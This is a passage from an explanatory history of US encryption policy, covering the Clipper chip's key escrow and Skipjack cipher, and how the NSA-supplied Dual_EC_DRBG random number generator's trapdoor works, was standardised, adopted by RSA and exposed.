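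A 32-bit checksum would have fixed the problem by raising the average search time on one card to about five years. The 128-bit field was already full, though, and enlarging it would have meant redesigning much of the equipment. Blaze suggested making room by leaving out 16 bits of the encrypted session key, which police would then have had to find by brute-force search. He thought this would take a few seconds at most. According to Denning and Smid, the production cards would instead be able to pause or lock up after too many false fields. Blaze had warned that this kind of fix would let an attacker lock other people's cards by adding noise to their messages.

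### Was Skipjack any good?

The government kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could use the design to build compatible devices that didn't give the government access. But the secrecy prevented cryptographers from testing the cipher as they had tested DES, and some suspected a trapdoor. The administration therefore invited outsiders to examine it in private. Five accepted, including Denning and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES.

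The reviewers first met in late June 1993 and reported five weeks later. *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher by a mathematical shortcut, and concluded that its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES. Assuming that the cost of computing halved every 18 months, the reviewers calculated that the cost of breaking Skipjack by brute-force search would take 36 years to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES.

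The reviewers were reassured that nobody had shown they could break DES. This was weak evidence, and within five years someone had done it. But the reviewers' conclusion didn't depend on it. At the speed of EFF's 1998 DES-cracking machine, trying every Skipjack key would have taken more than 400,000 years.

The review had more serious limits. The reviewers didn't have time to evaluate the cipher on the NSA's scale, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested it. They learned that dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. The reviewers also ran some tests of their own, with programming help from NSA staff. A sceptic of the NSA would not have found this very reassuring. The report also covered only the cipher. Brickell and colleagues postponed their verdict on the rest of the system, including the access field, where Blaze found his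 flaw the following year.

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after the Clipper programme failed. A group of academics posted their first findings the next day, according to *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998). Within about a week they found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations would let an ordinary computer break it in seconds.

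They had more trouble with the real cipher. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) gives the best-known result, an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds. The attack is a variation on the differential cryptanalysis that IBM had protected DES against, but the attacker looks for a difference that can never occur instead of a likely one.

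Skipjack encrypts a message in blocks of four 16-bit words. If two blocks differ only in their second word when they enter round 5, they cannot differ only in their first word when they leave round 28. Working forwards from round 5 shows that their fourth words must be the same after round 16, but working backwards from round 28 shows that those words must be different. An attacker can therefore rule out any trial key that implies a pair of blocks met both conditions.

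With at least 17 billion chosen plaintexts, this eliminates about seven-eighths of the keys, and the attacker tries the rest. The whole attack takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, only four times faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys, so it was far from practical. It also doesn't extend to the full 32 rounds. One spare round is a thin safety margin, but the reviewers' conclusion held up, and the cipher the NSA had given the public was strong.

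### Arguments for and against escrow

Clipper's cipher was strong, but people still disagreed about whether they should give the government their keys. The Association for Computing Machinery's panel took no joint position on Clipper. It included people from both sides, among them Denning, Diffie and Clinton Brooks, the NSA official who had written about "engineering" NSDD-145.

Denning and Smid, who supported Clipper, called wiretaps essential for preventing and solving serious crimes, including terrorism and organised crime, and argued that widespread encryption would deprive police of them. The White House stressed that Clipper gave police no new legal powers. Supporters also expected it to make illegal wiretaps easier to discover, because an official who wanted a key would have to ask two other agencies and leave a record. A Clipper phone was clearly more private than the unencrypted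 phones that almost everyone used.

The evidence that encryption was already hampering police was weak. In March 1994 the FBI's director told Congress that a survey had found 91 recent court orders that police could not fully carry out, but 59 involved mobile phones or special calling features such as call forwarding. The FBI was mostly worried about the future, which was reasonable because telephone equipment lasts for years.

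Critics asked why a criminal would buy a phone that the government had announced it could decrypt. Supporters could answer that people generally use whatever is in the shops. Landau and colleagues noted that Clipper could preserve wiretaps only if it drove other secure phones off the market. Critics therefore suspected that a ban on other encryption would follow. In April 1993 the White House left open the question of legal restrictions. It later ruled out new laws limiting encryption, in an answer that EFF circulated, but another administration could have reversed that position.

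People also worried that whoever obtained both sets of key halves, along with the means to decrypt them, could listen to every Clipper user. The government's answer was the system of split keys, safes and paired officers, which would have made theft by one dishonest employee very difficult. The system offered less protection against a government that decided to misuse the keys, because both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch. Civil liberties groups cited the illegal surveillance that Congress had uncovered in the 1970s. Denning and Smid listed the safeguards in detail but did not assess how well they would work.

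Foreign customers had the best reason to refuse Clipper, because the US government would hold the keys. A German company had little to gain from such a phone, and by March 1994 a trade association had found 152 foreign products that used DES. American firms feared they would have to make one version for the government market and another for everyone else. Semaphore, a small company, said that export rules had already kept it from competing for seven contracts worth $1 million.

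National security officials thought the export rules were working despite the foreign products. They believed that the organisations that mattered would buy from well-known suppliers rather than download a program from the internet, and that the leading suppliers of computers with built-in encryption were American. They may have been right about buyers' habits in 1994, but this was an argument for restricting exports of strong encryption and gave foreigners no reason to choose Clipper.

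### Why Clipper failed

AT&T's phone was the only product that used the Clipper chip, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, and the chip was defunct by 1996. Blaze thought his paper might have hastened the chip's end, but he believed escrow would have failed anyway.

Cost was one reason. Clipper had to be hardware, since users could have modified a software version to leave out the access field. The chips cost about $15 each in batches of 10,000, and industry experts expected them to add $60 to the price of a finished product. Meanwhile, ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt messages in software at almost no extra cost, and free programs such as PGP gave people strong encryption without escrow.

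Clipper's key escrow also did nothing for the buyer. A company may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee loses the original or leaves, but it doesn't need one for phone calls, because if the key fails, the callers can hang up and try again. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), by Abelson, Anderson, Blaze, Diffie, Schneier and six others, makes this point. The paper was a response to the government's later proposals, which renamed escrow "key recovery" and in some cases let private companies hold the keys.

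"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) argued that the government's basic requirements created risks in any design. Any such system needs a secret that can unlock other people's data, and someone has to guard it for years while being ready to use it at short notice. Commerce Department rules gave key holders two hours to answer a request, at any time of day. Requests could come from any of more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, and a clerk might have little time to check whether one was genuine.

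Escrow also removes a protection called forward secrecy. If two phones delete the session key after a call, nobody can steal it later. With escrow, a spy can record the call and decrypt it later if the stored keys leak. Abelson and colleagues cited Clipper's flaws as a warning about escrow, not as evidence that the NSA's designers were incompetent. They thought escrow made an already difficult job much harder, and that nobody knew how to build a secure system on the scale the government wanted.

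Their paper presented expert judgement and did not estimate how often keys would leak. Some of its arguments apply more to a worldwide system with thousands of key holders than to Clipper, which had only two escrow agents and a modest number of phones. The arguments about forward secrecy and dishonest insiders apply to both.

In its 1996 study of cryptography policy, the National Research Council judged that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks, including the harm to police and intelligence work. It recommended against laws banning any type of encryption within the United States. It was more open to escrow than Abelson and colleagues, and advised the government to try it on its own systems before promoting escrow aggressively to everyone else.

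By the end of the decade the government had dropped escrow and relaxed the export rules. The disaster that police had predicted did not come quickly. Blaze reported that in 2010, police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six. He argued that investigators had found other ways to get it, since a message encrypted on the line is usually readable on the computer at either end. The figures may understate the problem, because police have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to be useless.

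Unlike the hidden trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, the government's access to Clipper was announced, so outsiders could test how well it worked. But Blaze needed cards from the NSA for his tests, and the cipher stayed secret until the programme had ended. Even so, people who didn't trust the escrow agents knew enough to buy something else. AT&T's customers could still buy models with the company's own ciphers, but no longer the DES phone.

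## Dual_EC_DRBG: how the trapdoor works

The NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four random number generators in NIST's 2006 standard. A programmer reading the generator's specification saw only standard mathematics and some unexplained constants. Somebody could have produced those constants in a way that created a trapdoor.

### Public numbers and secret numbers

Programs use some of a generator's output as secret keys and send some of it unencrypted over the network, because many protocols have each side send a fresh random number to prevent anyone from replaying an old conversation. The same generator often produces both kinds of output, so nobody should be able to work out the secret numbers from the public ones.

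When a browser opens an encrypted connection, for example, the server may send it a public random number and then pick a secret one, which it combines with a value from the browser to make the session key. An eavesdropper sees the browser's value and the public number. If they can predict the secret number from the public one, they can compute the same key and read the whole session.

A generator keeps a number called its state, which it changes as it runs. Anyone who learns the state can use the published algorithm to calculate all later output. Designers therefore compute the output from the state with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Dual_EC_DRBG uses multiplication on an elliptic curve as its one-way function.

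### Multiplying a point on a curve

The elliptic curves in the standard consist of the points (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ − 3x + b,

where b is a fixed number and all the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number p, as hours do on a clock. On P-256, the smallest of the three curves in the standard, p is 256 bits long.

To add two points, draw a straight line through them, find the third point where it meets the curve, and reverse the sign of that point's y-coordinate. To add a point to itself, use the tangent at that point. Multiplying a point P by a number s, written sP, means adding s copies of P together.

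A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, by computing 2P, 4P, 8P and so on, then adding the ones it needs. Finding s from P and sP is called the discrete logarithm problem. The second edition of the standard, NIST (2007), estimated that this would take about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256 and called it infeasible.

### The algorithm and the attack

Dual_EC_DRBG has a secret state s and two published points, P and Q. Write x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R. To produce each block of output, the generator does two things:

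1. It replaces s with x(sP).
2. It calculates x(sQ), removes the top 16 bits, and outputs the remaining 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

An attacker who sees the output can't feasibly work back from sQ to s, but they don't need to. For the next block, the generator will multiply P by the same s and take x(sP) as its new state, so the attacker only needs a way to get from sQ to sP.

Suppose the attacker knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

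d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented the resulting attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. It goes like this:

1. Take one 30-byte block of output and try all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible values of the missing 16 bits. Each gives a candidate for x(sQ).
2. Put each candidate into the curve's equation. About half match no point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,768. Each of the others matches two points, with opposite signs of y, but both lead to the same state, so either will do.
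3. Multiply each remaining point by d and take the x-coordinate. For the correct candidate, this is x(sP), the generator's next state.
4. Use each possible state to calculate the next output, and compare it with the output that the generator actually produced. Discard the states that don't match.
5. Run the algorithm forwards from the state that is left.

In their talk slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*, Shumow and Ferguson reported testing the attack with a Q they had chosen. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They suggested removing about half the bits of each x-coordinate instead of only 16 bits. On P-256, an attacker would then have to try about 2¹²⁸ values.

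### A worked example

A small example uses p = 31 and the curve y² = x³ − 3x + 6. The point P = (1, 2) is on the curve because 2² = 1 − 3 + 6. The tangent at P is horizontal and meets the curve again at (−2, 2). Reversing the sign of y gives 2P = (−2, −2), which is the same as (29, 29) because the numbers wrap round at 31.

Adding P repeatedly gives 40 different points. The next addition, 41P, gives a special "zero" point, and then the sequence starts again, so 42P = P. The points kP and (41 − k)P have the same x-coordinate, so this table covers all of them:

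| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(kP) | 1 | 29 | 20 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 27 | 23 | 15 |
| **k** | **11** | **12** | **13** | **14** | **15** | **16** | **17** | **18** | **19** | **20** |
| x(kP) | 24 | 26 | 6 | 25 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 30 | 18 | 17 |

The designer secretly picks 6 and publishes Q = 6P, which is (7, 7). The trapdoor is d = 7, because 7Q = 7 × 6P = 42P = P.

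In place of removing 16 bits, this small generator removes the tens digit of x(sQ) and outputs the last digit. A user starts it with the secret seed 5:

| Block | New state s | sQ as a multiple of P | x(sQ) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x(5P) = 2 | 12P | 26 | 6 |
| 2 | x(2P) = 29 | 174P = 10P | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | x(29P) = x(12P) = 26 | 156P = 33P, with the same x as 8P | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | x(26P) = x(15P) = 21 | 126P = 3P | 20 | 0 |

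The attacker sees the first two outputs, 6 and 5. The 6 could have come from an x-coordinate of 6, 16 or 26. No point on the curve has x = 16, so two candidates remain:

- If x was 6, the point was 13P (or its mirror image). Multiplying by 7 gives 91P = 9P, so the next state would be 23. From there the next output would be 1, because 23Q = 138P = 15P, which has x = 21.
- If x was 26, the point was 12P (or its mirror image). Multiplying by 7 gives 84P = 2P, so the next state would be 29. From there the next output would be 5.

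The generator did output 5, so the state is 29. The attacker can calculate the states 26 and 21 and predict the outputs 7 and 0 without learning the seed.

### Why the constants don't reveal who knows d

On the small curve, anyone can find the trapdoor by looking it up in the table. P-256 has about 10⁷⁷ points, too many to list in such a table.

Some value of d always exists, because the number of points on each of the standard's curves is prime, which makes every nonzero point a multiple of every other nonzero point. The important question is whether anyone knows d, and nobody can tell from the published points. A designer who wants a trapdoor picks a random secret number e, publishes Q = eP, and calculates d from e, while an honest designer picks a random point Q and never learns d. Both methods make every possible Q equally likely, so the results look the same. Q would also look the same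 if a designer had made it from a secret number and then destroyed the number.

Shumow and Ferguson said they didn't know how the designers had chosen Q and that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor on purpose. Schneier, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, added that the generator was fragile even if nobody knew d, because anyone who computed d by solving a single discrete logarithm problem could break every copy that used the same points.

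A designer can avoid the suspicion by choosing Q in a way that others can check. For example, the designer can publish a seed, put it through a hash function (a public scrambling function whose output nobody can control), and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Because the designer did not start from a secret number, finding d would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. P must also be fixed in advance or chosen in a checkable way. Otherwise the designer could generate Q from the seed, pick d, and publish P = dQ.

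The 2007 standard allowed users to generate their own points by a method that could be checked. But it recommended the published ones, and products that needed federal security certification had to use them.

### Testing the attack on real software

The basic attack needs at least one full block of output, and it wasn't obvious that real connections revealed that much. In May 2014 Dickie George, the former NSA technical director who had worked on evaluating DES, said he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover the state in real life. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) quotes him as saying, "No one has done it yet." Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and several colleagues had already posted the results of such a test in April 2014.

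For that study, *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested four implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects web pages and much other internet traffic. All four were libraries, which are packages of code that programmers build into their products. Two were versions of BSAFE, from the company RSA, one for the C and C++ programming languages and one for Java. The others were Microsoft's SChannel, which is part of Windows, and a government-certified version of OpenSSL, which is free.

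The researchers didn't know d for the official points. They therefore chose their own secret number, used it to generate a new Q, and put this in each library in place of the official one. This required a lot of detective work, because three of the libraries did not come with readable source code. They then recorded encrypted connections and attacked the recordings, as an eavesdropper with the trapdoor would. Here are the longest times the attacks could take on a small cluster of 16 processors:

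| Library and situation | Usable output bytes in a row | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C and C++ | 31–60 | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, using earlier connections | 28 | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, using a single connection | 30 on average | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the exact time unknown | 32 | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number also unknown | 32 | 83 minutes |

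The times differ mostly because of small programming decisions. At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends a public value containing 28 random bytes. BSAFE for Java exposed only these 28 bytes of a 32-byte x-coordinate, so an attacker had to guess the other four, which meant about 4.3 billion candidates instead of 65,536.

The C version of BSAFE saved leftover random bytes for later use. As a result, the server's 32-byte session identifier and its 28-byte public value formed one continuous stretch of output, which always included a complete block and part of the next. The attacker didn't know where the block began, but trying all 30 possible positions required testing fewer than two million candidates.

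SChannel generated its secret key before the public value, so an attacker couldn't use the public value to predict the key. They could instead start from an earlier connection or from the session identifier. SChannel altered the identifier's first four bytes before sending it, so an attacker using it had to try about 215,000 possible originals along with the 16 missing bits. SChannel also reused the secret key for two hours, so an attacker who found it once could decrypt many connections.

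OpenSSL was unusual in two ways. A bug shut Dual_EC_DRBG down as soon as it started, even though the library had passed government certification. Probably nobody had ever used the generator in OpenSSL, unless a company had quietly fixed the bug, which was easy to do. The researchers fixed it for their tests. OpenSSL also mixed the time to the microsecond, a counter and the process ID into every request for random numbers. The attacker had to guess any of these values they didn't know, and each unknown bit of the counter doubled the time the attack took.

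Checkoway and colleagues estimated that an attack typically cost between $0.00001 and $1 in electricity, except in some of the OpenSSL cases. An eavesdropper could also record traffic and decrypt it years later. If the server signed its messages with DSA or its elliptic-curve version, two common signature methods, breaking a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, and the attacker could then impersonate the server.

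The study answered George's challenge and showed what someone with the trapdoor could have done, but not whether the NSA had or used it. It also left the number of exposed servers uncertain. Of 21.8 million servers that responded to a scan, 720 showed the distinctive marks of BSAFE for Java. The C version, which was the easiest to attack, left no such marks by default. About 2.7 million servers appeared to use SChannel, but Microsoft had left Dual_EC_DRBG off by default.

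### The extra step added in March 2007

The standard let programs mix "additional input", such as the time, into the state at the start of each request. The generator hashed the input and XORed the result, h, with the state. In the 2006 version, this step could block the trapdoor even if the attacker knew the input.

To see why, suppose a program asks for one block at a time. The attacker recovers sP from the first block as usual. But with additional input, the generator's next state is x((s ⊕ h)P), and the attacker has no obvious way to calculate this from sP and h without knowing s. If the generator had added h instead of XORing it, the attacker could easily have calculated (s + h)P as sP + hP.

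In March 2007 NIST added a step at the end of every request, in which the generator replaces s with x(sP) before mixing in any new input. The attacker can calculate x(sP) with the trapdoor, so they know the number that the generator will XOR with h.

In the worked example, the state after the first block is 2, and the attacker recovers the point 2P, whose x-coordinate is 29. Suppose h is 3. In the 2006 version, the generator XORs 3 with the old state, 2, which the attacker doesn't know and, on a real curve, couldn't work out from 2P. In the 2007 version, the generator first changes its state to 29. The attacker knows this number, XORs it with 3 to get 30, and calculates the next state as x(30P) = 24.

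NIST said it made the change for "backtracking resistance", which means that someone who steals the current state can't work out earlier output. In the 2006 version, a thief could calculate the most recent block of output from the stolen state. The new step prevented this, which was a real though small benefit. But Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that the generator could have had the same protection with less computation if it had produced its output first and then mixed in the new input and updated the state. That order would not have restored the trapdoor.

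*Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, a page on the researchers' website Dual EC DRBG, offers the theory that the NSA noticed that additional input had broken its trapdoor and persuaded NIST to change the standard. The page also says that the purpose of the change is unclear. The mathematics is consistent with the theory, but also with a clumsy attempt to fix the problem that NIST described.

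The change mattered less in the software that Checkoway and colleagues tested, where none of their attacks depended on it. Three of the libraries used no additional input, and OpenSSL's 32-byte session identifier ran over into a second block, which was enough to make the trapdoor work in either version. SChannel calculated the new step but then discarded the result, apparently by mistake, which made it slightly faster to attack.

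### Extended Random

In 2008 Eric Rescorla, of the company RTFM, and Margaret Salter, of the NSA, proposed Extended Random, an addition to TLS that let the browser and server exchange longer public random values. The Department of Defense had asked for it and funded the work.

For someone with the trapdoor, the longer values would supply the bytes that TLS normally left out. They would reveal a complete block of output on P-256, so the attacker would have to try about 2¹⁵ points instead of 2³¹, or 65,536 times fewer. Even the slower attack took about an hour on 16 processors, so the difference would matter little for a single target but a great deal to an agency that wanted to decrypt millions of connections. Extended Random could also expose the two larger curves in the standard to attack. With only the usual 28 bytes visible, an attacker on the P-384 curve would have to guess 160 missing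 bits, which is infeasible.

The proposal justified the longer values differently, saying that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level for "cryptographic parity". According to Dual EC DRBG's *Extended Random*, cryptographers don't commonly use that phrase, and the proposal didn't define it. The existing 224 random bits were already ample for avoiding repeats. If a server generated 10¹⁸ such values, the chance that any two would match was less than 1 in 10³¹. The researchers found no way the addition improved security, but allowed that the NSA might have sincerely believed that it did.

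Extended Random never became an internet standard. BSAFE for Java contained code for it, but RSA had switched it off with a single setting in the version the researchers examined. The code worked when they switched it on. They had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with it enabled, but an earlier survey of internet traffic had found that about one connection in 77,000 included a request for it.

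## Dual_EC_DRBG: how it was adopted, exposed and turned against its users

### One algorithm, three committees

In 1998 X9, a committee that writes banking standards for the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), began work on random number generators. ANSI is a private organisation whose membership fees keep out most universities. The work made little progress until about 2003, the year John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, joined. In a December 2013 talk, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalled that the work eventually became mainly a US government effort. Staff from NIST and the NSA did most of the writing, with some help from the NSA's Canadian counterpart. The NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG, along with the two points, P and Q, that could hide a trapdoor.

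The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, was already well advanced with its own standard, which didn't include the algorithm. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved ISO's draft, and most of the 150 or so comments were requests for minor corrections. The United States objected to the entire document and attached a 153-page replacement, an early version of the X9 standard that contained Dual_EC_DRBG and the NSA's points. In 2005 ISO published a standard that included the algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues, who reconstructed this history, called it a "rather blunt takeover".

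NIST wrote its own version in parallel, with largely the same authors and text, partly because the public couldn't see X9's documents. Several NSA employees took part in a NIST workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson, of the security company Entrust, presented the algorithm. It was far slower than the alternatives, but he claimed that it offered "increased assurance" because its security rested on one well-known problem, finding discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve. This was true only for attackers who didn't know the trapdoor. NIST published a full draft in December 2005 and gave outsiders six and a half weeks to comment.

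Much the same people wrote the three standards that included the algorithm, though an outsider might have assumed that three groups of experts had examined it. Kostyuk and Landau think the NSA went to ANSI and ISO first to keep academics from examining the algorithm early. They also note that NIST often built on other standards bodies' work, so the order would not have looked odd at the time.

### Warnings before and after approval

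The standard listed two authors, Kelsey and his NIST colleague Elaine Barker. Kelsey (2015) said in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST had named its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements, which made it hard for readers to tell whether the agency was involved.

Kelsey didn't know where Q came from. In October 2004 he emailed Johnson, who replied that Q was essentially "the public key for some random private key". This meant that somebody had picked a secret number and multiplied a point by it, which is how a designer would make a trapdoor. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q in a standard way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

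According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson reported the trapdoor attack to the ANSI committee in 2005, two years before he and Dan Shumow made it public. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices that used those points to qualify for government certification, and it thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. To the committee, the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". Kelsey said the obvious remedy would have been to put new points in the standard that anyone could check. But at least one company had already built a product with the original points, so the committee kept them and made new ones optional.

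NIST was poorly placed to argue. It had four cryptographers when it approved the algorithm, and Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" in a draft on the elliptic-curve generator's security. He asked for help from Johnson, another committee member or "one of the NSA guys". NIST was therefore relying on the algorithm's designers to check its own description of the algorithm. Kostyuk and Landau add that NIST asked whether anyone had corrupted the design, and found no evidence of it, when it should have asked whether anyone could have. Inspecting the published points could not have shown whether anyone had, because a Q chosen to create a backdoor looks the same as one generated honestly.

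Outsiders found a different fault, which NIST could verify itself. The generator removed only 16 bits from each x-coordinate, so the number of curve points that could produce a given output varied, typically by about 0.4%. Outputs that more points could produce came up slightly more often. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the bias was worse than Johnson had described. He thought its practical effect was modest but that a generator built on number theory should not have such a flaw. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, two researchers in Eindhoven, improved the attack and declared the generator insecure.

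NIST approved the algorithm in June 2006 without removing the statistical bias, and offered users an optional workaround. Gjøsteen's paper had arrived after the deadline for comments, but NIST acted on two other sets of late comments, one of them from Johnson. The most obvious repair, outputting far fewer bits at a time, would also have closed the trapdoor and protected users from the NSA, even if NIST had only meant to fix the bias.

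Two cryptographers from Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic-curve cryptography, took part in the ANSI discussions. In a provisional patent application of January 2005, the two, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, explained the trapdoor, described how "trusted law enforcement agents" might use it, and showed how to prevent it by generating Q from a published seed. The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense, which could have asked for a secrecy order but recommended against one. The World Intellectual Property Organization published the full text in July 2006, a month after NIST approved the algorithm.

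Hardly any cryptographers noticed the patent application until December 2013. Brown said that he had tried to make the problem known "at first quietly", and had expected X9 and NIST to withdraw the points once other people publicised it. Bernstein and colleagues conclude from the patent records that the NSA knew about the trapdoor by April 2005. Their dates show when the Department of Defense received the application, but not who read it. Even so, the NSA's response to Ferguson's report suggests that the agency knew about the trapdoor before NIST approved the standard.

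Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007 made the trapdoor widely known. That November, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007) advised people not to use the algorithm "under any circumstances". NIST left the algorithm in the standard and wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. This was a weak reason to keep it, since Schneier had just explained that nobody could prove who had them.

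Schneier couldn't see why the NSA wanted the algorithm, since it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly and the trapdoor was "rather obvious". By the end of the year, most cryptographers who followed the subject considered it dead. Yet in 2013 NIST's list of certified generators showed it in dozens of commercial software libraries.

### Certification and the NSA's points

An appendix to NIST's standard explained how to generate new points but advised users to keep the official ones, "to avoid using potentially weak points". A bigger obstacle to using other points was FIPS 140-2, a certification companies needed to sell encryption products to federal agencies. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* notes that NIST's standard required products seeking this certification to use the official points. The laboratory tests for the algorithm didn't allow any others.

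A cautious company could still use one of the other three generators in the standard. The rule mattered most to companies that weren't worried about the trapdoor, or whose customers had asked for Dual_EC_DRBG.

The rule may have begun as an oversight. Bernstein and colleagues found it in the X9 draft of June 2004, and the committee left it unchanged when it later added the option of new points. But the rule made the NSA's offer to let others choose their own points nearly useless. NIST could have recommended a new, checkable Q to everyone and still certified the NSA's existing devices with the old one. As far as Kelsey knew in 2013, nobody had ever used the standard's method for generating checkable points.

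### The contract with RSA

Dual_EC_DRBG spread because RSA, one of the best-known companies in computer security, made it the default in its BSAFE library. Many programmers accepted the standard settings and so used the algorithm without choosing it.

Citing two sources familiar with the contract, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that set this default. The payment was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed thought RSA had been wrong to agree, and several said government officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security. RSA had helped lead the opposition to Clipper in the 1990s. According to Kostyuk and Landau, its business staff made the decision to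 accept the deal, not its technologists.

RSA told Reuters that it always acted in its customers' best interest, made its own decisions about its products, and never designed or enabled backdoors. Two days after the story appeared, RSA issued a longer statement "categorically" denying that it had signed a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into BSAFE. It said it had made the generator BSAFE's default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had later relied on NIST's guidance.

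This denial was narrower than it sounded, because RSA did not deny taking the money and Menn had not reported that RSA knew about the flaw when it signed. The cryptographer Matthew Green conceded in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that using the algorithm could have been innocent, since NIST had approved it. The approval might explain why RSA kept the algorithm as its default after 2006, but by its own account RSA chose that default two years earlier. RSA also kept it for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

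At least nine security experts withdrew as speakers from RSA's annual conference in February 2014, according to ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). The chairman, Arthur Coviello, argued in his speech there that press coverage had left out details that would clear the company. He also supported moving the NSA's defensive staff into a separate organisation, as the President's Review Group had proposed.

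### What the Snowden documents show

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica used Snowden's documents to report on the NSA's efforts to defeat encryption. They described a programme called the SIGINT Enabling Project, which cost about $250 million a year. The NSA wrote in its budget request that the programme would, among other things, "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards for public-key technology. The budget also covered secret work with technology companies, and the published figures don't show how much went on standards.

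The first articles did not name Dual_EC_DRBG. Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) that the leak pointed to a "2006 NIST standard". But the *New York Times* had also reported that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered the standard's fatal weakness in 2007, which left little doubt about the algorithm's identity. According to the newspaper, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The agency had written the standard and pushed ISO to adopt it, and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". The newspaper named the algorithm a few days later.

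The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The NSA designed the algorithm and supplied its points | Kelsey, who helped write the standard, said so |
| The NSA tried to influence encryption standards for the benefit of its spying | Its own leaked budget request |
| The NSA put the weakness in deliberately | The *New York Times*'s description of classified memos |
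| The NSA kept the secret number that opens the trapdoor | Inference from Johnson's email and the agency's later conduct |
| The NSA used that number to read people's messages | None |

The evidence strongly suggests that the NSA kept the secret number behind Q. It could have destroyed the number after generating Q, but then switching to a new, checkable Q would only have required the agency to update its own devices, and it would have had little reason to stop Johnson from talking about the idea.

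### The NSA's defence

The NSA declined to comment on Menn's story. Dickie George, who had retired from the agency's defensive directorate, said at a conference in May 2014 that the NSA had wanted the algorithm for its own use and needed it in the standard. He said he had told the people writing the standard that nobody else would use it, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". He also said he had been happy for others to choose different parameters.

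The NSA may well have wanted to certify its own equipment. But if it expected nobody else to use the algorithm, it is hard to see why it would have paid RSA to make it the default in software for everyone. George's account also doesn't explain the ban on discussing a safer Q.

Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, conceded in *Encryption and the NSA Role in International Standards* (*Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, 2015) that the agency should have stopped supporting the algorithm as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor. He called its failure to do so "regrettable" and wrote that the cost to the Department of Defense of switching was not a good enough reason to continue. He didn't say whether the NSA knew the secret number. He also treated the mistake as a slow response to other people's research, although the NSA had defended its classified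 points to the ANSI committee before that research became public.

### The 2014 review

NIST reopened the standard for comment within five days of the first articles and strongly recommended that month that people stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

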